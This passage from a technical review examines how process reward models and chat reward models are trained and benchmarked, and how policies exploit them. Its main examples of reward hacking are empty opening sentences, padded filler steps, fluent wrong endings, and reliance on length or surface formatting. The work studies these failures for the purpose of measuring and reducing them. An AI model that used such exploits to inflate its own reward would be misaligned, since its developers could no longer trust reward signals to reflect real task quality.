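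The researchers tested PRISM under fresh optimisation in one experiment, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO. Accuracy on GSM8K was 42.5% with PRISM as the reward and 31.2% with the original PRM. On MATH-500 it was 15.8% with PRISM and 14.2% with the original, and PRISM did slightly worse on two of the other four benchmarks. The comparison includes neither the untrained policy nor a run on the exact reward. As a rough guide, the Qwen2.5 policy of the same size in the GSM8K runs by Ackermann and colleagues scored 37.5% before training. Prompts and training data differ, but training with PRISM may have improved GSM8K accuracy slightly, and training with the original PRM may have reduced it.

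The loss gives a reason for caution, because adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves $r^+ - r^-$ unchanged. Training therefore doesn't fix how high the scores should be after one partial solution compared with another. This matters in GRPO, which compares whole solutions that soon have different beginnings and lengths. For example, PRISM learns whether an empty opening sentence is better than an alternative at the same point, but nothing in the loss penalises a response for stopping after that sentence. Since PRISM starts from the same Qwen PRM that gave the empty sentence a perfect score, repeating the AIME run with PRISM as the only reward would directly test the remedy.

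## How the source of step labels shapes a process reward model's errors

The criteria for a good step in a PRM's training labels partly determine whether it gives high scores to empty sentences or to elaborate mistakes. Developers get these labels from people, from completions sampled at each step, from a language model that judges the steps, or from the final answers of whole solutions. The labels differ in what they measure and how often they are wrong.

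### Human marks

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, its reference solution and the policy's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the first major mistake counted as right, and that step and all later ones as wrong. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

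Lightman and colleagues released their 800,000 labels as PRM800K. The labels for each solution also stop at the first wrong step, but labelers could mark a step neutral if it was subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor suggestion.

An opening such as "Let's work through this carefully" contains no mistake under either rule. Uesato's annotators would have labelled it correct, while Lightman's might have labelled it neutral. Lightman and colleagues leave open whether a neutral step counts for or against a solution. Counting neutral steps against a solution would reduce the reward for filler but also penalise harmless remarks.

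The choice of solutions to label also matters. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current best PRM. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. But nobody had optimised the generator of these solutions against the PRM, so they probably included few of the strange outputs that a heavily optimised policy produces.

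Because human labels are expensive, Lightman and colleagues also used their largest PRM to label training data for smaller models. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and labelled them in three ways: with the large PRM's step scores, with its label for the whole solution, and with an answer check. The small models trained on step labels did best under best-of-500 selection at every amount of data. Training on the large PRM's whole-solution labels also beat training on the answer check, which the researchers attribute to the check accepting solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. A small PRM trained on the large one's labels can inherit its errors, much as a proxy can inherit those of a synthetic gold. Final accuracy was still measured against the answer key, so errors that led to wrong answers could not count as improvements.

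### Labels from completions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human annotators with a language model called the completer. From each step $i$ the completer writes $N$ completions, with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. If $a^*$ is the reference answer, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y_i^{\mathrm{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for some } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\mathrm{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

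If six of eight completions from the step "3 × 12 = 36 rolls" end in the correct answer, 13, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.75.

Hard labels can mark a wrong step as good or a right step as bad. Suppose a solution starts with the wrong step "3 + 12 = 15 rolls", and the completer still reaches the right answer 15% of the time, either because it corrects the mistake or because it makes a second one that cancels it. With eight completions, at least one reaches the right answer with probability $1 - 0.85^8$, or 73%, and the wrong step then counts as good. Suppose instead that the step is right, but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds from there only 20% of the time. All eight completions fail with probability $0.8^8$, or 17%, and the right step then counts as bad.

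| Completions per step | Wrong step marked good (15% recovery) | Right step marked bad (20% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 80% |
| 4 | 48% | 41% |
| 8 | 73% | 17% |
| 16 | 93% | 3% |

More completions reduce false rejects but increase false accepts. *Math-Shepherd* reports that on 160 GSM8K steps that people had also labeled, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more, apparently because of false accepts.

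A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. Requiring two successes out of eight lowers the false-accept rate in the example to 34% but raises the false-reject rate to 50%. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million solutions and found that the resulting PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. No single threshold can separate right steps from wrong ones, because the success rate also depends on how hard the problem is.

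Sampling completions from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It samples completions from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it searches the second half next, and otherwise the first half. With eight completions per test, a 16-step solution needs about 32 completions instead of 128. The method also stores the completions in a tree and runs the same search on them, which produced 1.5 million labels.

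A false accept does more damage in a binary search. Suppose the first mistake is in step 3 of 16, but one of the eight completions from step 8 recovers. The search moves on to steps 9 to 16, so steps 3 to 8 all count as right and a later step gets the blame. OmegaPRM also prefers to search certain completions, according to

$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{1 - \mathrm{MC}(s)}\, \beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the success rate from the partial solution $s$, $\mathrm{len}(r)$ is the length of the completion $r$, $L$ is a constant, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at most 1. The first factor favours wrong completions of promising starts, which should be the most informative mistakes. The second factor disfavours long completions, so the PRM may see few of the long, padded solutions that policies write when they exploit a PRM.

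### Judges, and agreement between judges and completions

A language model can also label each step as right or wrong. Like a human annotator, this judge assesses the step itself, but it is a learned verifier, so a PRM trained on its labels can pick up its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge 860,000 solutions that they had also labelled using completions.

They then kept only the solutions for which both methods put the first error at the same step, about 40% of the total. A PRM trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

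Some arithmetic suggests why filtering didn't clearly beat the judge. Suppose the two methods err independently on a certain kind of step, with rates $e_1$ and $e_2$. Among the steps where they agree, the error rate $e$ satisfies

$$\frac{e}{1-e} = \frac{e_1}{1-e_1} \cdot \frac{e_2}{1-e_2}$$

If completions wrongly reject 17% of right steps and the judge rejects 5%, about 1% of the right steps that remain after filtering have the wrong label. But if completions accept 73% of wrong steps and the judge accepts 30%, 54% of the remaining wrong steps have the wrong label, compared with 30% when using the judge alone. Filtering works well on mistakes from which the completer rarely recovers. With a 2% recovery rate, for example, only 7% of the remaining wrong steps would have the wrong label.

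### Labels implied by outcomes

A PRM can also be trained without step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model only on whether whole solutions are right, but in a form that also yields a score for each step. PRIME, the method that updates its PRM during training, uses the same idea. The paper's model outperformed a baseline similar to Math-Shepherd with less than 1/38 of the training data, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. The lack of improvement may be because completion labels also get all their information about correctness from final answers.

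Outcome labels can teach a model to recognise wrong steps, at least on easy problems. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained on GSM8K matched 85% of the human step labels but 77% of its own outcome labels. They suspect that recognising a right step is easier for the model than working out the final answer in advance.

The method looks weaker on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that two PRMs of this kind, both called EurusPRM, were worse than a majority vote at selecting solutions. Both also flagged errors in more than half of the GSM8K solutions that had none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a PRM trained on pseudo labels instead of real step annotations was very poor at locating errors.

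### Which exploits each kind of label makes likely

Human marks and judges assess whether a step is correct. Completions estimate the chance that a particular completer will succeed from there. Applied to the baker's problem, the two measures come apart:

| Step | Correct? | Completer's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's work through this carefully" | Yes, or neutral | Unchanged |
| "36 is divisible by 4" | Yes, or neutral | About the same |
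| "Half of 36 is 18, so 18 remain" | Yes | Rises a little |
| "3 + 12 = 15 rolls" | No | Falls, but not to zero |
| "The answer is 13", after flawed steps | No, if any earlier mistake counts | 1 |

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, show why the chance of success rises even when every step is correct. Suppose the completer's next step is wrong with probability $e$, and its chance of success is $V_r$ after a right step and $V_w$ after a wrong one. Before that step its chance is $(1-e)V_r + eV_w$, so a right step raises it by

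$$e\,(V_r - V_w)$$

Suppose a step is wrong with probability $e$ = 0.2, and the chance of reaching the correct final answer is $V_r$ = 0.9 from a right partial solution and $V_w$ = 0.1 from a wrong one. A correct step then raises the chance of success from 0.74 to 0.90, because it removes one opportunity for a mistake. This assumes that success is more likely from a right partial solution than from a wrong one, which is usually true.

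When a process reward model scores whether each step is correct, a policy can exploit it by stating trivial facts, repeating the question or stopping after an opening remark. If it instead estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, the policy can copy features that successful solutions tend to share, such as standard notation or a familiar method.

At the last step, nothing remains to complete, so the completion label is just the answer check. The PRM then acts as an ORM and can give a high score to a fluent wrong ending. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this shift. Four PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and the larger Skywork model, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

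Tiwari and colleagues observed two collapses that fit this account, one into elaborate wrong mathematics with Skywork and one into an empty opening sentence with Qwen. But the Qwen PRM is the model that Zhang and colleagues released, and its labels came from completions as well as a judge. The completion-based labels should have given an empty opening no credit for progress.

The hard threshold probably explains much of this. If the completer solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight completions from an empty opening succeeds is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. The hard label is then usually 1, and the filter keeps it because the judge finds no mistake either. A soft label would have been about 0.3. Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering, but neither of their tests includes responses that stop after the opening. Hard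 labels may therefore have improved their test results while making this exploit easier.

### Why best-of-n and error location rank PRMs differently

*ProcessBench* (2024), with its 3,400 marked solutions, scores a PRM by the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of flawed solutions where the PRM locates the first error, and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. Zhang and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter PRMs on this benchmark and on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks:

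| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completions, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders under best-of-8 and on ProcessBench. Only the two middle rows use the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, all to MATH problems, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of human labeling.

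The differences under best-of-8 are also small, and none of these PRMs beats majority voting, which scores 66.2%. More than two-thirds of the one-point gap between the new completion labels and the human labels comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. The gap on ProcessBench is much larger and harder to dismiss.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why the tests disagree. First, best-of-8 grades only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is flawed. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of right answers on GSM8K problems have flawed reasoning, as do 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. A PRM that misses the flaw gets credit for choosing such a solution, while one that correctly gives it a low score can lose accuracy.

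PRMs often miss flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in about 4% of them, compared with 33% for one trained on PRM800K from the same base model. The released 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, which was trained on a larger filtered dataset, located it in 56%. That PRM also scored 67.6% under best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, so a PRM can do well on both tests.

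The third reason is the shift towards judging the final answer described above, which helps under best-of-8 but not in locating earlier errors.

The rule for combining step scores also affects the results. The best-of-8 figures in the table multiply the step scores, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. PRMs trained on completions instead estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and these chances overlap from step to step. If they are 0.74, 0.90 and 1 after three correct steps, their product is 0.67, although the solution is certainly right. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on completions did significantly better using only the last score, while the other PRMs did worse. The table therefore probably understates the best-of-8 results for completion labels.

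ProcessBench also shows how the errors change with difficulty:

| Source of labels | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: sound solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, new data | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Judge, same new data | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People, PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The PRM trained on completions found the most errors on easy problems but rejected almost half of the sound solutions on hard ones. We would expect this if correct steps in hard problems were often mislabeled. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite fault on Omni-MATH, accepting 95.0% of sound solutions and locating only 4.0% of errors. So completion labels don't always lead to the same kind of error, and the kind probably depends on both the completer and the problems.

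### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning after training

Uesato and colleagues counted the wrong final answers that trained policies gave on GSM8K. They also had people check 200 right answers from each main system for flawed steps. In one flawed solution, the policy wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the right number.

The policies learned by expert iteration, in which the policy writes many candidate solutions, a selector keeps some, and the policy learns to imitate those. The selector was either the answer check, an outcome reward model (ORM), or a process reward model (PRM). Some policies first learned from human-written solutions, while the others started from a prompt with five examples.

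| First stage | Selector in expert iteration | Choice of final solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples | Answer check | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Five examples | Answer check | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
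| Human-written solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Policies trained with the answer check got almost as many answers right as those trained to imitate people, but a larger share of their right answers had flawed reasoning. Replacing the answer check with an ORM lowered that share from 12.4% to 5.5%. The annotators often disagreed, though. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 22.8% if only one did.

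The ORM and the PRM led to similar results, but this is only weak evidence that the source of the labels hardly matters, because the comparison changed more than the labels. The PRM started from the ORM's parameters, so the two may have shared many errors. The ORM chose among 96 complete solutions, while the PRM chose among 96 candidates for each step. Training lasted at most five rounds and the researchers kept the best round, so a later collapse would not have shown up. They also expect outcome and process labels to agree more in math than elsewhere, because wrong steps in math usually lead to wrong answers.

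### Attempts to clean the labels

Recent work treats the mistakes in completion labels as noise to remove. *SCAN* (2025) attributes them mainly to the completer's limits and proposes a labelling process that corrects its own errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) focuses on completers that reflect on earlier steps and repair them. When these completers reach the right answer despite a wrong step, that step looks good, so the method corrects for this overestimation and then refines the labels over several rounds.

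*Math-Shepherd* found that larger completers gave better labels, but reflection complicates the usual advice to use a stronger one. If a completer repairs a wrong step half the time, at least one of eight completions reaches the right answer 99.6% of the time, so nearly every such step is labeled good. Stronger completers therefore reduce false rejects on hard problems but may increase false accepts.

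Another approach is to create mistakes whose location is known. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checking to construct wrong solutions with a controlled first error. These labels don't depend on whether a completer happens to reach the right answer, but they cover only the kinds of error the method can construct.

Cleaner labels should help most with random mistakes. If a label means "no error so far", then marking an empty opening sentence as correct is accurate, and cleaning the labels would leave that exploit in place. Removing it requires a different kind of label, or training examples of responses that stop without solving the problem.

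### Execution as a source of labels for code

In code, a step can sometimes be tested directly. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) introduces PRLCoder, which trains policies with a PRM for code. According to *ReCode* (2025), the PRM scores individual lines and is trained on labels made by altering or rewriting lines and running the compiler and tests. For example, changing "<" to "<=" in a loop may make a test fail, so the new line is labeled bad. If the tests never reach the boundary case, the faulty line is labeled good, so gaps in a test suite lead to errors in the PRM.

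Most unfinished programs can't run, so steps are hard to label in the order a policy writes them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) says CodePRM gets its step labels from tree search and execution. *FunPRM* (2026) argues that CodePRM isn't a PRM in the usual sense, because its reward model needs execution results as input and so can't score a partial program. FunPRM instead treats each function as a step and adds a method for correcting noisy rewards.

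*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses functions as steps and gives each its own unit tests. It trains the policy directly on preferences based on the test results, without a PRM. Such labels measure whether a function is correct, so they could have the same weakness as human marks. If every passing function added to the reward, a policy could increase its reward by splitting a program into many trivial functions.

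*CodeTool* (2025), which concerns programs that call external tools, combines both kinds of measure. One reward checks whether the code at the current step runs correctly, and the other estimates how much the step helps to complete the task. The second should discourage steps that run but achieve nothing, if its estimate is accurate.

### Has anyone tested label sources under training?

No published experiment appears to have varied only the source of the step labels and measured how far a policy exploits each PRM during training. Lightman and colleagues varied only the labels in their small-scale comparison but deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues labeled the same solutions using both completions and a judge, but report only best-of-8 and ProcessBench results. Tiwari and colleagues trained policies against two PRMs, but these differ in their training data and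 in how they combine step scores, as well as in the source of their labels.

*Math-Shepherd* used a PRM trained on completion labels as the reward for PPO, which raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. PPO with an ORM raised it to 31.3%. Before PPO, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the majority vote was more accurate, at 42.3% compared with 41.1% for the PRM.

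The researchers suggest that their PRM was too weak to supervise the improved policy. Exploitation could also explain the results, since training makes the policy produce more of the mistakes that the PRM rewards. We can't distinguish the two explanations without the PRM's reward curve, and differences of one or two points on 500 problems are uncertain anyway.

Liu and colleagues write that PRMs may suffer severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning because their signals are noisier, possibly for lack of step annotations. Researchers could test this directly with Zhang and colleagues' 860,000 solutions, which already have labels from both completions and a judge. They would train one PRM on each set of labels, then train policies with each PRM as the only reward, once under the last-score rule and once under the lowest-score rule. In all four runs, they would log accuracy, length and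 the share of responses without a final answer. If both PRMs lead to empty responses under the lowest-score rule but not under the last-score rule, the scoring rule is the more likely cause. If the outcome instead depends on the labels under both rules, the labels are the more likely cause.

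## Comparing reward model results in math and code with results in chat

The tests described so far need an answer key or a test suite, but developers also use reward models for open-ended chat, which has neither. Results from math and code could carry over to chat in three ways. The reward models that best resist exploitation in math might also resist it best in chat. The same types of failure might appear in both domains, even if in different reward models. And a remedy that works in one domain might work in the other. Each of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

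### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

Many reward models score both chat responses and answers to math and code problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork to train policies on math problems and on chat prompts. A reward model trained on one set of preferences probably has some of the same biases in both domains, such as a bias toward tidy formatting. In both domains, selection also favors responses that the reward model overrates.

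The main reason for doubt is that a reward model can sometimes solve the math problem itself. If it calculates that 13 rolls are left, it can reject Solution B however fluent the text is, but it can't check a letter of condolence this way. *RewardBench 2* offers some evidence that being able to solve the problem matters. On its math questions, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and Qwen models are strong at math. A reward model may therefore resist exploitation in math because it can solve the problems, which won't protect it in chat.

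Quality in chat also comes in degrees, and people disagree about it. A reward model trained on their preferences can learn to favor whatever sways them, including length and flattery. A math experiment can detect a preference for length, but it may miss a preference for flattery because math problems give the policy little opportunity to flatter.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on rankings in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), tests reward models on checkable answers and on human preferences. They then trained policies with some of the same reward models and had people judge the results.

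The checkable part has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. The prompts come from MATH, MBPP Plus, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Four language models supplied the responses, and all 32 responses to a prompt came from the same model. Frick and colleagues mostly dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. This removes lucky guesses, but also the hard problems on which best-of-n is riskiest.

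The human preference part has 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The pairs cover 20 models and more than 121 languages.

For the training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, 500 from MATH and 500 from MMLU-Pro. Nine general-purpose reward models each scored all the responses. The highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers then trained one policy per reward model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

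$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\beta$ a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the starting policy, than the rejected one.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three untrained models. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting policy. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 44-point gap means people would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting policy, though the differences were within the margin of error.

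Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and these ratings. Accuracy on the human pairs was the best predictor, and MATH was the best of the five checkable benchmarks. The published scores for the nine reward models allow a fuller calculation. These are the correlations between each checkable measure and the ratings:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on pairs | Area under the curve | Best-of-n score |
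|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| MBPP Plus | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| IFEval | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Average of the five | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The area under the curve measures how well the scores separate right responses from wrong ones across all prompts. For the human pairs, LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* gives the scores on hard prompts, which lead to these correlations:

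| Measure on the human pairs | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on single pairs | 0.71 |
| Separability (how often it tells two models apart with confidence) | 0.40 |
| Agreement with people's win rates, model by model | 0.33 |
| Agreement with people where it is confident | 0.12 |
| Brier score (error in its confidence, sign reversed) | 0.06 |
| Kendall correlation with people's ranking of the 20 models | 0.06 |
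| Spearman correlation with the same ranking | −0.05 |

A reward model can rank 20 language models much as people do and still be a poor source of training labels. Training depends on judging individual responses, and errors in those judgments can cancel out when whole models are ranked.

Nine reward models are too few to establish the correlation of 0.75 for MATH, which has a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.94. Leaving out Athene-RM-70B, which did best on both MATH and the ratings, lowers the correlation to 0.61. The choice of measure matters almost as much as the choice of benchmark, since the figure for GPQA rises from 0.15 to 0.45 between the first two columns. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the checkable measures predicted them as well as before, while the human pairs predicted them slightly less well.

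The same scores suggest that math and code shouldn't count as one domain. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on MATH correlates at 0.90 with accuracy on the hard human pairs, but at only 0.16 with accuracy on MBPP Plus. InternLM2-7B-Reward came second on MATH and last on MBPP Plus, where its accuracy of 44% was below chance. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B came first on code and seventh on math.

Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence about exploitation, because DPO in this form puts little pressure on the reward model. Choosing the best of 16 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8, and the reward model scores nothing the policy writes after training begins. A policy that drifts towards an exploit therefore gets no further reward for it. PPE shows that reward models accurate in math tend to label chat responses well. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may reveal overoptimization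 that their experiment could not.

### Rankings under more pressure

*RewardBench 2* covers more reward models and includes PPO. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, focus (whether a response stays on topic) and ties (questions with several equally good answers). For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one acceptable response out of four.

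The researchers used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven tasks. The correlation between the average benchmark score and the average task result was 0.87. Factuality was the best single predictor. The math domain was an especially strong predictor for GSM8K, MATH and the programming problems in HumanEval+, so in this case a ranking carried over from math to code.

PPE's weaker link between math and code may come partly from its choice of reward models. A set of 113 reward models includes poor ones that do badly at everything, which raises any correlation, whereas the nine in PPE's training experiment were all popular and high-performing. PPE's result is therefore more relevant to a developer who has already narrowed the choice to good reward models. The 0.87 is also weak evidence about chat, because only one of the seven tasks, AlpacaEval 2, consists of open-ended conversation.

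Even the benchmark's top entries can score very differently across domains. Among the 21 leading entries, the two with the highest math scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as judges, have the two lowest scores for focus. This is partly a selection effect, because an entry that is weak in one domain can make the list only if it is strong in another.

The PPO experiment used 17 reward models and a policy that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks before training. The researchers found that results dropped when the policy and the reward model came from different base models, and also when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used in PPO. How well a reward model performs therefore depends partly on the policy and prompts, and a ranking from math runs with one policy may not hold if either changes. The runs also had a KL penalty, and the researchers report the best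 checkpoint of each, so a late collapse would not appear in the results.

Kim and colleagues tested more directly whether overoptimization in math predicts other outcomes. They measured overoptimization with $\gamma$, the gap between the proxy and true reward curves relative to the true reward. Across their 14 reward models, $\gamma$ was closely related to accuracy under both best-of-64 and PPO, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO. They also compared how well their 16 benchmark designs predicted PPO results. Designs that tracked $\gamma$ more closely generally predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. One design with an r² near 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another had an r² above 0.83 for PPO.

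They conclude that developers shouldn't build a benchmark to maximise its correlation with $\gamma$, because $\gamma$ depends on the optimisation method and its settings. A benchmark tuned to $\gamma$ under best-of-n could end up measuring something specific to best-of-n. The reasoning is sound, but the numbers support it only weakly. With 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance.

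Kim and colleagues also tried their preferred benchmark design, three right and three wrong responses from varied models, outside math. With nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, this design predicted results on the coding benchmark MBPP+ better than existing benchmarks did. For safety, where a language model judged whether the policy had refused or complied, r² was not significant, and the rank correlation was just over 0.6, below the roughly 0.7 usually required for significance with nine models. The design carried over to code, and perhaps to safety, but the experiment did not test whether the reward models that did well in math also did well in safety.

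Among studies from 2026, the one by Yin and colleagues measures policies in both domains under PPO without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. Some of the results were:

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
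| Math | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The last two columns show win rates in open-ended conversation. The policy trained on chat prompts did about as well in math as the one trained with the answer check, though it was never rewarded for a checked answer. With the reward model, 60 rounds of updates in each domain also didn't cause the collapse in math accuracy seen in earlier proxy-only runs.

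These results show that a policy's gains can transfer, but they don't show how well a reward model resists exploitation. Some Qwen models improve in math even under random rewards, and none of the eight configurations in the main comparison uses a random reward. The main chat scores come from a language model judge, which may share the reward model's preferences. However, the gap persists when Arena-Hard adjusts for length and formatting, with the chat-trained policy scoring 77.0% and the one trained on the answer check scoring 62.8%.

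Yin and colleagues also repeated the chat run with two smaller reward models from the same family. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2 (61.2%, against 54.0% and 53.5% for the other two) but the worst on Arena-Hard (79.4%, against 80.3% and 81.3%). Since the order of three closely related reward models differs between two chat benchmarks, a math benchmark is unlikely to predict it.

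### Types of failure

There is stronger evidence that reward models fail in similar ways in math, code and chat. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the response pairs of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some rewrites, such as paraphrases, typing errors or rows of quotation marks, apply to any text, while others are specific to one domain. The code rewrites include renaming variables, and adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. In RewardBench's math pairs, the right answer is always in a box and the wrong one always follows an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

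All ten reward models in the test lost accuracy in this way, sometimes falling below chance. They included small and large models, and both ordinary scorers and language models acting as judges. Reward models are therefore sensitive to surface features in chat, safety, math and code. The size of the losses is less consistent, because the scorer with the highest accuracy on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate on 18 of the 28 rewrites.

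Such a test shows that a weakness exists but not that a policy would exploit it. For example, a policy gains nothing by labeling its own correct code as bad. A policy can also exploit a weakness that the test barely detects. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained earned much of its reward through phrasing, although rewording ordinary solutions had hardly revealed that weakness.

Favoring longer responses lowers a reward model's accuracy in code but improves its agreement with people in chat. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which apparently just favors the longer response. It agrees with people on 59.8% of the hard pairs, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models in the training experiment. Its accuracy is 50% on MATH, no better than chance, and 31% on MBPP Plus. Tests reveal these errors in code, but a chat evaluation based on people's votes may count the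 same preference as a strength.

Policies wrote filler steps to raise their scores from a process reward model (PRM), largely because the step scores were added up, so extra steps could increase the total. This resembles the preference for long responses in chat, but a chat reward model that gives one score to the whole response has no such sum to inflate. If it also favors long responses, the preference must come from what it learned.

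*HARVE* (2026) breaks the failures down by type of edit, using a benchmark in which each pair contains a good response and one altered to exploit the reward model. Across eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, the average share of pairs ranked correctly ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. Every reward model had at least one clear weakness. One ranked only 21.4% of the pairs correctly for a type of edit called hedge stripping, which presumably removes expressions of doubt. The largest reward model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of edit.

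If weaknesses are this specific, a reward model with a good average can still be exploited, because one weakness is enough. Frick and colleagues found a hint of this in PPE. When they summarised each reward model by its weaker categories of human preference pairs instead of its average, the correlation with the ratings peaked at 0.80. The improvement is in the expected direction but too small to mean much with nine reward models. A math test covers at most the weaknesses that affect math, so it can show that a reward model is exploitable but can't rule out exploitation in chat.

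### Remedies

Wu and colleagues also tested a remedy that crosses domains. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses from open-ended conversations, and had a language model paraphrase each response. For a response $y$ with human rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, training minimises

$$\left(R(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha \left(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

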